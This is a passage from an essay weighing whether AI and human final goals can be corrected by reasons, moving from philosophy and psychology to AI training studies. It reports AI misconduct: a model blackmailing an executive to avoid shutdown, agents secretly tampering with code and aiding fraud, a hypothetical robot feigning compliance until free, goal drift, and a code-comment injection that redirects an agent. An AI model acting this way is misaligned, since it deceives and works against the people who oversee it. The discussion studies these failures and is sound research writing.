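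Someone can think that ends answer to independent reasons and still accept the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which minds are possible, not whether their goals are good. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a version of the thesis without taking a side on moral realism. He defines intelligence as efficiency in achieving goals, and his version of the thesis excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

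He then argues that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal, perhaps making giant cheesecakes, that no efficient system in the real world could have. They must also believe that a determined human society with vast resources could not build such a system in a million years, and that no training process or course of evolution could produce one. Even if giant cheesecakes really are worthless, it is hard to see how that would make such a system impossible.

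Armstrong also considers an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a plan would lead to. People could connect it to a fairly ordinary AI that wanted giant cheesecakes. The ordinary AI would ask about each plan and choose the one that led to the most cheesecake, and together the two would pursue cheesecakes superintelligently. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build an oracle. If they argue that anything able to predict so well would also care about the results and refuse to help, they have to explain why predicting so well requires caring.

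Armstrong says he is discussing which agents can exist, not how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent. But he argues separately against the idea that superintelligent AIs would all converge on a few goals. He says an AI with a bad goal would try to keep that goal while improving itself or designing a successor, and convergence requires nearly every such attempt to fail. This assumes that the argument for goal preservation is correct. An AI that was one of Scanlon's rational creatures might not try to keep its goal once it judged that the goal was bad.

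### Reflection as part of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who worry about superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. These people predict that AI will greatly exceed us in virtually every domain and escape our control, which requires *general* intelligence. But the orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence could also reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to ask whether this was worth doing, and stop, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

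Müller and Cannon see four ways to resist this. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or they might be able to but not do it. They might reflect but never revise their goals, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon say that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and would act on whatever goals it had. He leaves open how often it would reflect, which may depend on its design, but he expects reflection to change its final goals rarely or never. His reason is the argument for goal preservation. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips the switch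 would lead to. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in sight, and promised to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeyed, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips.

The human examples don't settle whether ends answer to reasons. Müller and Cannon say that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with others, as Frank does, but an AI that wants only paperclips has no other final goal to conflict with that one. Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about our final goals, not a sign of greater intelligence. This is probably true of some people, but we can't assume that everyone who has given up a goal after thinking about it was confused in this way.

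Häggström admits a weakness in his argument. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was better than making paperclips by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. But this answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

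According to Häggström, we could expect the AI to give up paperclips if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't rule it out. Parfit believed in objective truths about reasons but denied that knowing them is always enough to motivate someone. Scanlon holds that rational creatures generally act on their judgements about reasons, but this is part of what he means by "rational", and an AI could plan better than any human without being rational in his sense. Müller and Cannon's examples show at most that reasons can move some intelligent agents, but the Tall Order requires them to move every sufficiently intelligent one.

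Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of asking where an AI's final goal could settle if it kept changing. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and perhaps in only one place if the Tall Order is right. Between these possibilities, there might be several stable goals, each attracting the goals that start near it. Designers would then have to work out which were good and start the AI near one of those. An AI that started near a bad one would also revise its goal as it reflected, and it might not be able to tell from its own judgements that the goal was changing in the wrong direction.

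## What human learning and value change show

People revise their ends by reflecting on them, but also by trying things and finding that they like them or can't stand them. We often describe this as learning what we want. Experience may correct ends in these cases much as the clouds corrected Ana's belief about the weather. Or people may be learning only about themselves, or about the means to something they already wanted.

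### Pleasure as a kind of observation

In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) describes an acquaintance called Michelle, whose employer looks after plants in offices. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves. Michelle tried to save it because replacing plants was expensive and her job included keeping costs down. She pruned it, watered it carefully and gave it rooting hormone, and it recovered. She found this thrilling. Afterwards she wanted to care for trees for its own sake, and more generally to bring living things back to health, and she decided her next job would involve doing so.

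Millgram compares what happened to Michelle with looking in a fridge. If Ana opens the door and sees a carton of milk, she comes to believe that there is milk without inferring it from her other beliefs, and it will be hard to talk her out of it. In Millgram's view, pleasure plays the same part in deciding what to want. It is a judgement that something is desirable, which a person makes while experiencing the thing, without inferring it from other judgements.

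Displeasure is the opposite judgement. Another of Millgram's acquaintances, Pat, worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm but soon hated it and fought with the boss, and each job was shorter than the last. It took her a long time to realize that waitressing itself was making her miserable. She finally quit on the first day of a new job, before taking an order. Pat treated her misery as a sign that she was doing something wrong.

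A Humean could say that Michelle had always wanted pleasure and discovered a new way to get it. Millgram replies that Michelle wants to tend trees, not to get pleasure by tending trees. He thinks that treating pleasure as the goal is like treating conviction as the goal of inquiry. People usually finish an investigation more convinced than they started, but they were after the truth. Someone who only wanted to feel convinced could spend the day with persuasive salesmen, though they would probably stop convincing her once she realized what she was doing. He says pleasures likewise turn hollow when we think they have nothing to do with whether a thing is worth having.

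This is a good argument against the idea that pleasure is everyone's only goal, but it is less persuasive as an argument that pleasure detects what is desirable. Seeing a carton is evidence of milk because Ana would be much less likely to see one if the fridge were empty. For Michelle's pleasure to be evidence in the same way, she would have to be less likely to enjoy reviving trees if doing so weren't worthwhile. Millgram accepts that pleasure can mislead, and gives drug addicts as an example. But we can call a pleasure misleading only if we have some other way to tell what is desirable.

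People also agree far more about what is in a fridge than about what is enjoyable. Millgram answers that different things are desirable for different people, so their pleasures ought to differ. That fits Michelle and Pat well, but the more desirability depends on the person, the more each woman's discovery seems to be about herself. An AI that took pleasure in giant cheesecakes could use the same method to confirm, with each new cheesecake, that they were desirable for it.

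Experience can more clearly help when an end is still vague. Bernard Williams gave the example of someone deciding what would make an entertaining evening. Millgram points out that this person can't work out by logic alone whether a troupe that mimes inanimate objects is entertaining, but he can find out by going to the theatre.

### Ends as hypotheses

John Dewey thought that enjoying something raises the question of whether it is good but doesn't answer it. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, he compares saying that something has been eaten with saying that it is edible. Someone who says it has been eaten is reporting an event, while someone who calls it edible is predicting what will happen to people who eat it, and must know how the food affects the body to do so responsibly. "Satisfying" and "satisfactory" differ in the same way, since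 to call a job satisfactory is to predict that it will go on serving its purpose. Dewey would therefore not have taken Michelle's thrill as proof that a life spent on trees was good. She would also need to know what the thrill depended on and what else would follow from such a life.

Dewey wanted people to treat all their principles about what is good as hypotheses, test them by acting on them, and alter them in light of the consequences. He found it strange that we take such care over our beliefs about distant physical objects but are content with haphazard beliefs about what should govern our deepest interests.

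It is hard to know which consequences count against a hypothesis of this kind. Suppose Frank tests the principle that his restaurant comes first by living by it for a year. He finds that he has made more money and knows his daughter less well. Whether this refutes the principle depends on how much each matters, which is what he wanted to find out. Dewey doesn't offer a ranking, because he thinks serious moral conflicts are mostly between things people have already found good, and that no table of values can settle them in advance.

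Frank can judge the results only by his other values, which he can test in turn. Scientists must also rely on some theories while they test others, but an instrument can give a reading that none of their theories allows for. Frank's year gives him evidence about money and bedtimes, but not about how much they matter.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher develops Dewey's approach by arguing that progress can consist in getting away from a problem, not only in getting closer to a destination. Bicycles, for example, have improved enormously since the 1860s without anyone having to know what a perfect bicycle would be like. On Kitcher's view, a change in what people value is progress if it overcomes something they were justified in seeing as a problem, and if they would remain justified in accepting the change however long they went on inquiring. The abolition of slavery is one of the clearest examples.

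This approach suits Frank and Pat, who both had problems they could notice without a theory of the good life. But someone still has to judge what counts as a problem, and many slave owners saw none in slavery. The cheesecake AI has problems with foundations and refrigeration, but it doesn't see its love of cheesecake as a problem, although the people whose land it takes would. Kitcher expects people to improve their methods of judging values as they improve the values themselves. That may well happen among people who have to live together and listen to one another's complaints, but we have less reason to expect it of an agent that can ignore everyone else's complaints.

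### Desires that carry expectations

Peter Railton proposes a mechanism that would let desires learn from experience, in a chapter of the collection that Lauria and Deonna edited. He thinks that a belief and a desire both consist of an attitude, an expectation that the attitude produces, and a tendency for the attitude to strengthen or weaken as experience meets or disappoints the expectation. His main example is a law graduate who joins a leading New York firm, works extremely hard and becomes a partner ahead of schedule. She then finds that she isn't satisfied, and says she has learned that this isn't the life she wants. Her desire and an ordinary belief compare like this:

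| | Believing that a shop is open | Wanting to be a partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitude** | Confidence that it is open | A favourable feeling towards being a partner |
| **Expectation** | The door will open | Life as a partner will be satisfying |
| **Revision** | A locked door reduces the confidence | A disappointing life reduces the desire |

Railton himself sets out the orthodox reply, that only the lawyer's beliefs have changed. She wanted a satisfying life from the start and wrongly believed that a partnership would give her one. She has changed her mind about the job, as Hume did about the fruit.

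To test this reply, suppose that at 25 the lawyer had read a completely accurate account of a partner's life. If she would have lost interest at once, the orthodox reply is probably right about her. But she might have believed every word, still wanted to be a partner, and lost the desire only after a year as one. In that case, a change in her beliefs wouldn't explain why she lost the desire. Railton finds support for this possibility in Hume, who says that people can be fully convinced that a distant good is the greater one and still be drawn to the nearer one. If a desire can persist when a belief changes, correcting the belief won't always correct the desire.

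The orthodox reply is also suspiciously easy to give. Millgram imagines someone who starts out wanting a blender and, after some thought, wants a food processor instead. A defender of the reply can say that perhaps he really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. If he then decides to buy expensive spices, the defender can say that he must really have wanted excitement in the kitchen. The defender can always find a more general desire behind the change, and will probably end up with a desire for happiness. But no one can work out what to do from a desire for happiness until they have decided what their happiness would consist of, and the lawyer seems to have been revising exactly that.

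Even if the orthodox reply fails, Railton's model may not show that ends correct themselves. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post about an earlier statement of his view, considers someone who wants to try an exotic fruit and expects a new and pleasant taste. If he ultimately wants the taste, the fruit is only a means. If he wants the fruit for its own sake, the taste isn't part of what he wants, and a disappointing taste just causes the desire to fade. Another of its examples is someone who gets a painful "brain freeze" whenever he eats ice cream. He comes to dislike ice cream for itself, even after he learns how to avoid the pain. Experience has changed a final desire without revealing anything wrong with ice cream.

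Railton answers that a change of desire counts as learning when it responds to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value. The ice-cream case presumably fails this test, but the test depends on there being genuine values. Railton's mechanism provides a signal and a process of revision, but the standard for judging the revised desire has to come from somewhere else.

Railton also says he has mostly considered simple cases, where experience shows people what the thing they wanted is really like. A mother who wants her children to do well after her death will never have the experience that could disappoint her. He thinks people can learn even in more abstract cases if they can detect, perhaps indirectly, that reality falls short of what they imagined.

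### Reward prediction errors

Neuroscientists describe learning from disappointment with a simple rule. The reward prediction error is the reward someone gets minus the reward they expected, and they revise their estimate by some fraction of it, called the learning rate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose the lawyer expects each month as a partner to be worth 10 to her. The first month is worth 4, so the prediction error is −6. With a learning rate of 0.5, her new estimate is 10 − 3 = 7. If every later month is also worth 4, her estimate falls to 5.5, then to 4.75, and gradually approaches 4. The rule also raises estimates that are too low. If Michelle had expected 2 from the dying tree and got 8, her estimate would have risen to 5.

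Timothy Schroeder describes how the brain does something similar in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. Cells that release the chemical dopamine produce a burst of it when a reward is larger than expected, keep to a steady level when it is as expected, and drop below that level when it is smaller. (Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, uses similar rules.)

Learning of this kind doesn't need to involve anything the person would recognize as a belief. Schroeder reports an experiment in which people learned by trial and error whether arbitrary pictures predicted "rain" or "shine". Patients with amnesia couldn't consciously recall any of the trials, but they improved almost as quickly as healthy people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, remembered the trials normally but did little better than chance. So the lawyer might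 gradually stop liking her job without concluding anything about it.

The rule moves her estimate towards 4, but it doesn't check whether the month really was worth 4. She might have been ill, or so used to the pleasant parts of the job that she no longer noticed them. Hume observed, in a passage that Railton quotes, that we value things less once we are used to them. A garden that is as lovely as ever may bring its owner a little less pleasure every year, and the rule will lower the owner's estimate of it accordingly.

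A reward prediction error corrects a forecast of reward, just as rain corrects a forecast of dry weather. For such errors to correct what someone *wants*, the rewards themselves would have to be right. According to Schroeder, part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, seems to work out how rewarding something is. Its responses to different things are fairly stable but can change.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

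An experiment with rats shows one way rewards can change. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught a small group of rats that when one metal lever appeared, a liquid about three times as salty as seawater would follow. Rats usually won't drink it, so the experimenters delivered it straight into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

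After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were dangerously short of sodium. The rats had never been in this state before. The next time the salt lever appeared, without any salt, they went straight to it, sniffed it, and grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When their sodium levels returned to normal a few days later, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

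The prediction-error rule can't explain this by itself. Under the rule, a lever with a learned value of −10 should have kept that value until the rats tasted salt in their new state and liked it. But they wanted the lever before they had any new outcome to learn from. Earlier studies found much the same with flavours instead of levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter flavour with salt. When they were short of sodium for the first time, they sought out the flavour even though there was no salt in it.

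The dopamine signal changes as well. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine cells while rats tasted salty water. In rats with normal sodium levels, activity fell below its usual rate. In rats short of sodium, it rose to peaks higher than those the same researchers had previously seen for sugar.

So the state of the body can reset what an animal finds rewarding, and in this case the new wants are clearly better for it, since a rat that is badly short of sodium needs salt to survive. But the rat didn't work this out. It seeks salt because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so when they lacked it, and the standard it now meets is survival. We could also say that the rat had the same utility function throughout, which values salt highly when sodium is low and not otherwise. By that description, the rat's circumstances changed but its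 final goals did not, as with the robot that grows whatever Ana wants.

### Whether judgements control rewards

People can also think about what is worth wanting, and their conclusions might correct what they find rewarding. On Scanlon's view of desire, a judgement about reasons is what moves a person to act, so the correction should be fairly direct. Schroeder argues that Scanlon's view doesn't fit what we know about the brain.

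When a person sees a friend, their brain prepares several movements at once, such as a hug and a handshake. A group of structures called the basal ganglia holds them all back and then releases one. Perceptions and thoughts influence which one it releases, but so do dopamine signals from the reward system. If judgements about reasons were the only source of action, it is unclear where they would fit in this process.

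They might be in the regions responsible for thought. They would then have to produce action largely without the reward system, and Schroeder finds only two ways they could. One bypasses the normal controls, as in the involuntary tics of Tourette syndrome. The other is habit, and neither is much like acting because you see a reason to.

Parkinson's disease suggests that judgements about what we have reason to do are not in the reward system itself. If they were, the disease ought to damage them. People with severe Parkinson's find it very hard to begin an action or switch to a new one, yet they don't change what they say they have reason to do, and it is very unlikely that they are all mistaken about their own opinions.

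A third possibility is that a judgement about reasons needs both systems to work together. Schroeder finds this more promising, but a taste or a colour can also trigger the reward system and move someone to act. Frank may reach for another slice of mango because of how the last one tasted, without judging that he has a reason to. Schroeder concludes that the evidence favours the Humean view that desires are a separate kind of state from beliefs.

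Schroeder argues strongly against the claim that every desire is a judgement about reasons, but his argument is much weaker against the claim that ends answer to reasons. Scanlon defined a judgement-sensitive attitude by what an *ideally rational* person would do, and ideal rationality presumably requires a healthy brain. Schroeder's account also allows judgements to influence desires, because thoughts send signals to the brain region that works out how rewarding something is. If Frank decides that the admiration of strangers is worthless, applause may eventually become less rewarding to him, though this would be just as likely if he were wrong.

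### Showing people conflicts among their values

Frank noticed his own conflict between the restaurant and his daughter. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach pointed out such conflicts to people and measured how they responded. Bardi and Goodwin explain that psychologists usually think of a person's values as ranked by importance. Rokeach measured this ranking by asking people to order 18 values, including freedom, equality and a comfortable life.

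*The Nature of Human Values* (1973) describes Rokeach's best-known experiments, in which students at Michigan State University ranked a list of values. Some of them then saw the average ranking by earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. Rokeach told them that the earlier students seemed to care much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that people who supported civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher, and invited them to compare their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

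More than 300 students took part. Over a year later, those who had seen the comparison had moved equality up more than two places on average, while the control group had hardly moved it. Some months after the experiment, the students received a letter, with no visible link to the research, inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organization. More than twice as many students from the first group responded as from the control group.

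Rokeach and his colleagues later tried the method on the public. In 1979 they broadcast a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*, in one part of Washington state and kept it off the air in a comparison city. People who watched it without interruption later ranked equality higher and gave more money to related causes. Viewers chose whether to watch, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with students, but it suggests that the effect wasn't limited to classrooms.

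Rokeach thought the students changed because the comparison made them dissatisfied with themselves. If he was right, they had both a signal that something was wrong and a reason of their own to respond. But, as with Frank, the conflict didn't determine how they should respond. A student could have decided that he had overrated freedom, or admitted that his own freedom was what he cared about. Rokeach's comment pushed the students towards equality, and someone who thought equality overrated could have written one that pushed the other way.

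Values can also change without any such confrontation. For a thesis at Michigan State, Hollen had people rank values before and after receiving persuasive messages, and compared their rankings with those of a control group that received no message. The messages changed how important people considered the values. Hollen tested some of the same people a month later to see whether the changes had lasted. A persuasive message could change someone's ranking whether or not anything was wrong with that ranking.

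### Asking people for their reasons

Rokeach told people something about their values, whereas Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, only asked people to analyse their reasons for their values. They suspected that values are like truisms, which nearly everyone accepts but hardly anyone thinks about. If so, people who tried to explain why they valued equality, for example, would find they had little to say, and their opinion of it might change.

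Maio and Olson ran three experiments. In the first, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. In the second, the ratings changed only when the experimenters hadn't given people arguments for the values, as we would expect if the ratings shifted because people had no arguments of their own. In the third, the effect appeared in people with a range of characteristics. Ratings made after the analysis were also worse at predicting people's related attitudes, but only among people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them.

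Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) give a reason to doubt that these people would have been right to trust their new ratings. Someone may like a painting by Monet and not be able to say why. If she has to give reasons, she may come up with whatever is easiest to put into words, perhaps that a haystack is a dull subject and some of the colours are unpleasant. She may then conclude from these reasons, at least for a while, that she doesn't like the painting much, even though they were not the basis of her original opinion.

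Wilson and his colleagues tested this by letting students choose a poster to take home. Students who first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from those who didn't, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Later satisfaction is closer to a test of improvement than a change of rating, and by this test reflection led to worse choices. The test is fair for posters, because the point of a poster is for its owner to enjoy looking at it. It would be a poor test of final goals in general, since Omohundro's book-loving agent would probably pass it even after the arsonist had altered the agent's goals.

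Thinking about reasons can also strengthen a value. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, asked people to think about their reasons regarding equality, then divided them into arbitrary groups. They treated others more equally than people who had only been reminded of equality. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had first built a case for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it than people who had prepared no defence.

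Anyone who values equality would welcome both results. But people who had built up a case for hierarchy might be just as hard to persuade otherwise, and we would hardly say that this made them right. The researchers could not have measured whether people's values had become more correct, because they had nothing to compare the values with. Psychologists who study how people estimate distances can check the estimates with a tape measure, but to count a higher ranking of equality as an improvement, researchers would already have to know how important equality is.

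### Wanting what one would rather not want

People with addictions often say that what they have learned to want is a mistake. Railton uses addiction to show that desire has two parts, which psychologists call liking and wanting. They normally go together, but an addict may crave a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving her pleasure. According to *Does Addiction Have A Subject?*, Berridge and Robinson found that the brain system that drugs target produces wanting, and that interfering with it does not reliably affect pleasure.

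In Railton's model, a disappointing experience should weaken the desire that led to it. But if wanting no longer depends on liking, an addict can be disappointed repeatedly and crave the drug as much as before. In the salt experiment, the rats went eagerly to a lever that had never brought them anything they liked, which shows how completely wanting can separate from past experience. Robinson and Berridge suggest that similar brain changes caused by drugs could make the cues for an already pleasant drug even more compelling.

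An addict who wants to stop can see that her craving is bad by her own standards, because it conflicts with her health, her job and her family. She gets plenty of signals that something is wrong and has her own reasons to fix it, but she lacks a process that reliably changes the craving. The cheesecake AI, by contrast, might be able to rewrite its goal instantly, but it has no other goal that would give it a reason to.

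The addict's standard comes from her other ends, so a Humean can explain her case without appealing to values independent of what she wants. But suppose that over several years the drug wore those other ends away, until she no longer cared about her job, her family or even her health. Her craving would no longer conflict with anything else she wanted, and she might sincerely say she was content. Most people would think she was now worse off than when she was struggling, though they would be judging her by ends she no longer has.

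## What training and testing AI systems show

A friend can't directly change the addict's desires, but developers can directly change an AI system by altering its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. An AI system might therefore lose a bad goal because its developers trained the goal away, or because the system found fault with it. Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions is about training.

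### How a prediction error changes the weights

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict text. The model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If the passage is "dark clouds usually bring rain" and the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.2 after reading the first four words, its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

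In a toy model with a single weight *w*, the probability of "rain" is 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), and each step of gradient descent adds the learning rate times (1 − probability) to *w*. With a learning rate of 1, training on this sentence three times raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.36, then 0.51, then 0.63. The weight moves less each time because the error is smaller.

When a model is trained to predict text, nobody has to mark its answers, because the passage contains the right ones. Many passages also expose the same fault. A model that reasons badly about percentages will mispredict text about medicine and mortgages, and both sets of errors push its weights towards better reasoning. But its predictions are checked against the text rather than the world, so it will learn to predict a popular mistake as readily as a truth.

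### Goals that get the same score

After this stage, developers train the model on scores for what it does. Suppose they train a gardening robot by giving it a point whenever it plants tulips, and in every training garden the tulips are red and the roses are white. Robots with very different goals would get full marks:

| What the robot aims at | Training gardens (red tulips, white roses) | New garden (yellow tulips, red roses) |
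|---|---|---|
| Tulips | Plants tulips | Plants tulips |
| Red flowers | Plants tulips | Plants roses |
| Giant cheesecakes, which it expects to be free to bake later if it pleases its trainers now | Plants tulips | Plants whatever it thinks will please them, until it is free to bake |

Since none of these robots makes an error in training, gradient descent has nothing to correct. False beliefs can also go uncorrected in training. The robot might have concluded that all tulips are red, which fits every garden it has seen. But in the new garden it would learn that this is false. A robot that wants red flowers would learn this too, and would then plant roses.

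Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, so its skills had carried over even though it wasn't pursuing the intended goal. The mistake became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

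### Whether training can correct values too

Critics of Yudkowsky's contrast reply that a loss function can penalize bad values just as it penalizes bad predictions. If half of a model's training examples concern how to treat people, a cruel answer will change its weights in the same way as a bad guess about rain. The feedback can also get more detailed as the model improves. A model that has learned never to lie would be penalized for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, and could learn the exception.

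This reply is right about the arithmetic, and the CoinRun result supports it. Moving the coin gave the agent a signal it had been missing, but someone had to think of moving it. Rain falls on Ana whether or not anyone scores her forecast, whereas people have to supply the signal about values. That signal covers only the cases they include and can judge, and they can't include every case that matters. For example, nobody could penalize an AI for seizing power once it had succeeded.

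How much this limits training depends on how far training's effects spread beyond the scored cases. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so a few more training examples might affect their behaviour widely. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained the model on examples of AI safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models rarely or never blackmail the executive in this test.

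That is good evidence that lessons can carry over to a different kind of situation. But when Anthropic's researchers tested AI agents working alone in high-risk situations, they also found other misconduct, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin concludes that removing one bad behaviour leaves the underlying motive in place, so that it leads to another. The evidence doesn't establish a common motive, since helping with fraud has no obvious connection with avoiding shutdown. It does show that developers can correct one fault while others remain undiscovered.

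### When trainers reward the means

People can also score the right cases and still give the wrong signal. Suppose Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream than by cooking more vegetables.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can have the worst possible result. Its example has three states: a common one worth 0, an unpleasant but necessary step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually has to wait there a long time.

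Suppose the flowers in Ana's garden bloom for one day and are worth 100 to her. The robot has to dig the day before, and the noise makes that day worth −1. It then waits 98 days on average before it can dig again. Ana is pleased to see the robot digging because she knows flowers will follow, so the reward function it learns from her reactions assigns 5 to each day of digging.

| What the robot does | Ana's real reward per day | Learned reward per day |
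|---|---|---|
| Digs once, then grows the flowers | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Digs every day | −1 | 5 |

The robot therefore digs forever and never grows a flower. With these figures, it would do so for any learned digging reward above about 1.01, or roughly 1% of what the flowers are worth.

In the general result, the learned reward mixes the true reward with the value of each state, which includes the rewards a person expects to follow. However small the share of value, the agent will get stuck at the unpleasant step if the goal is worth enough and the wait is long enough. Marklund and colleagues trace the confusion to a common way of learning rewards, in which developers show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that they prefer the one with more reward in it. If people judge the clips partly by what they expect to happen next, the learned reward will include those expectations.

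The theorem covers only this simple example, but Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Ana was right that digging leads to flowers, but training turned her belief about a means into the robot's final goal. If a blight meant that digging no longer produced flowers, Ana would notice and stop wanting the digging done, whereas the robot could keep digging even if it noticed too.

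### Keeping to a goal during a long task

The CoinRun agent never received a description of its goal. Language models can be given one in words, so researchers have tested whether they keep to it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. They might instruct a model to maximize profits while exposing it to pressure to reduce emissions, through news articles and emails from stakeholders. None of these messages contained an order to change the model's goal.

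The researchers scored each model's drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the investments it made under pressure with those it made without pressure. A model scored 0.2 if it put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal when there was no pressure and 60% when there was. Models simply given the goal of maximizing profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those given the goal of minimizing emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably. The best performer, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

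Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another. The longer the models spent on the temporary goal, the worse they were at returning to the real one. Models become more likely to repeat the patterns in the record of a task as it gets longer, and the researchers found signs that this was the cause. That would be a simpler cause than the one behind the robot that never stops digging, though the behavior looks a little similar.

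Newer models do much better under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in them over 30 rounds of trading. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. Some of the others identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. For example, they made suitable new investments without selling the unsuitable shares they had inherited. That looks more like poor execution than a change in their goal. The models that took over faced the same kind of pressure as before, and only the inherited record and portfolio were new. Neither was evidence that the assigned goal was a mistake, so any change in the models' conduct wasn't a correction.

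A drift score measures how far a model departs from its assigned goal, whether or not that goal was good. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told models running an emergency-room queue to put insured patients first, but deaths in the queue gave them a reason to put the sickest first. A model that put the sickest first would get a worse score, though most people would say it had improved.

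Goal drift also depends on the direction of the pressure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. The models seem to have judged their instructions by values they already had, as we would expect from the argument for goal preservation. The paper also warns that an attacker could describe a made-up security problem in a code comment to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction. The agent would then act against the people it was working for because of a false belief, even though its values had not changed.

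### Whether stated values guide what models do

Researchers also ask models what they prefer, usually by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For each of 100 outcomes, they wrote seven versions ranging from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

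GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these comparisons without reasoning first and 58.6% with it. For the smallest model in the same family, reasoning raised the figure from 25.3% to 58.2%. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. The improvement suggests that reasoning can make a model's preferences more coherent, as it did for Frank. It doesn't show that the preferences are better, because a model that always chose some terrible alternative over all seven versions would also pass.

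Even coherent preferences may have little to do with what a model pursues. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first ranked outcomes for seven models from their choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared pieces written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes:

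| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

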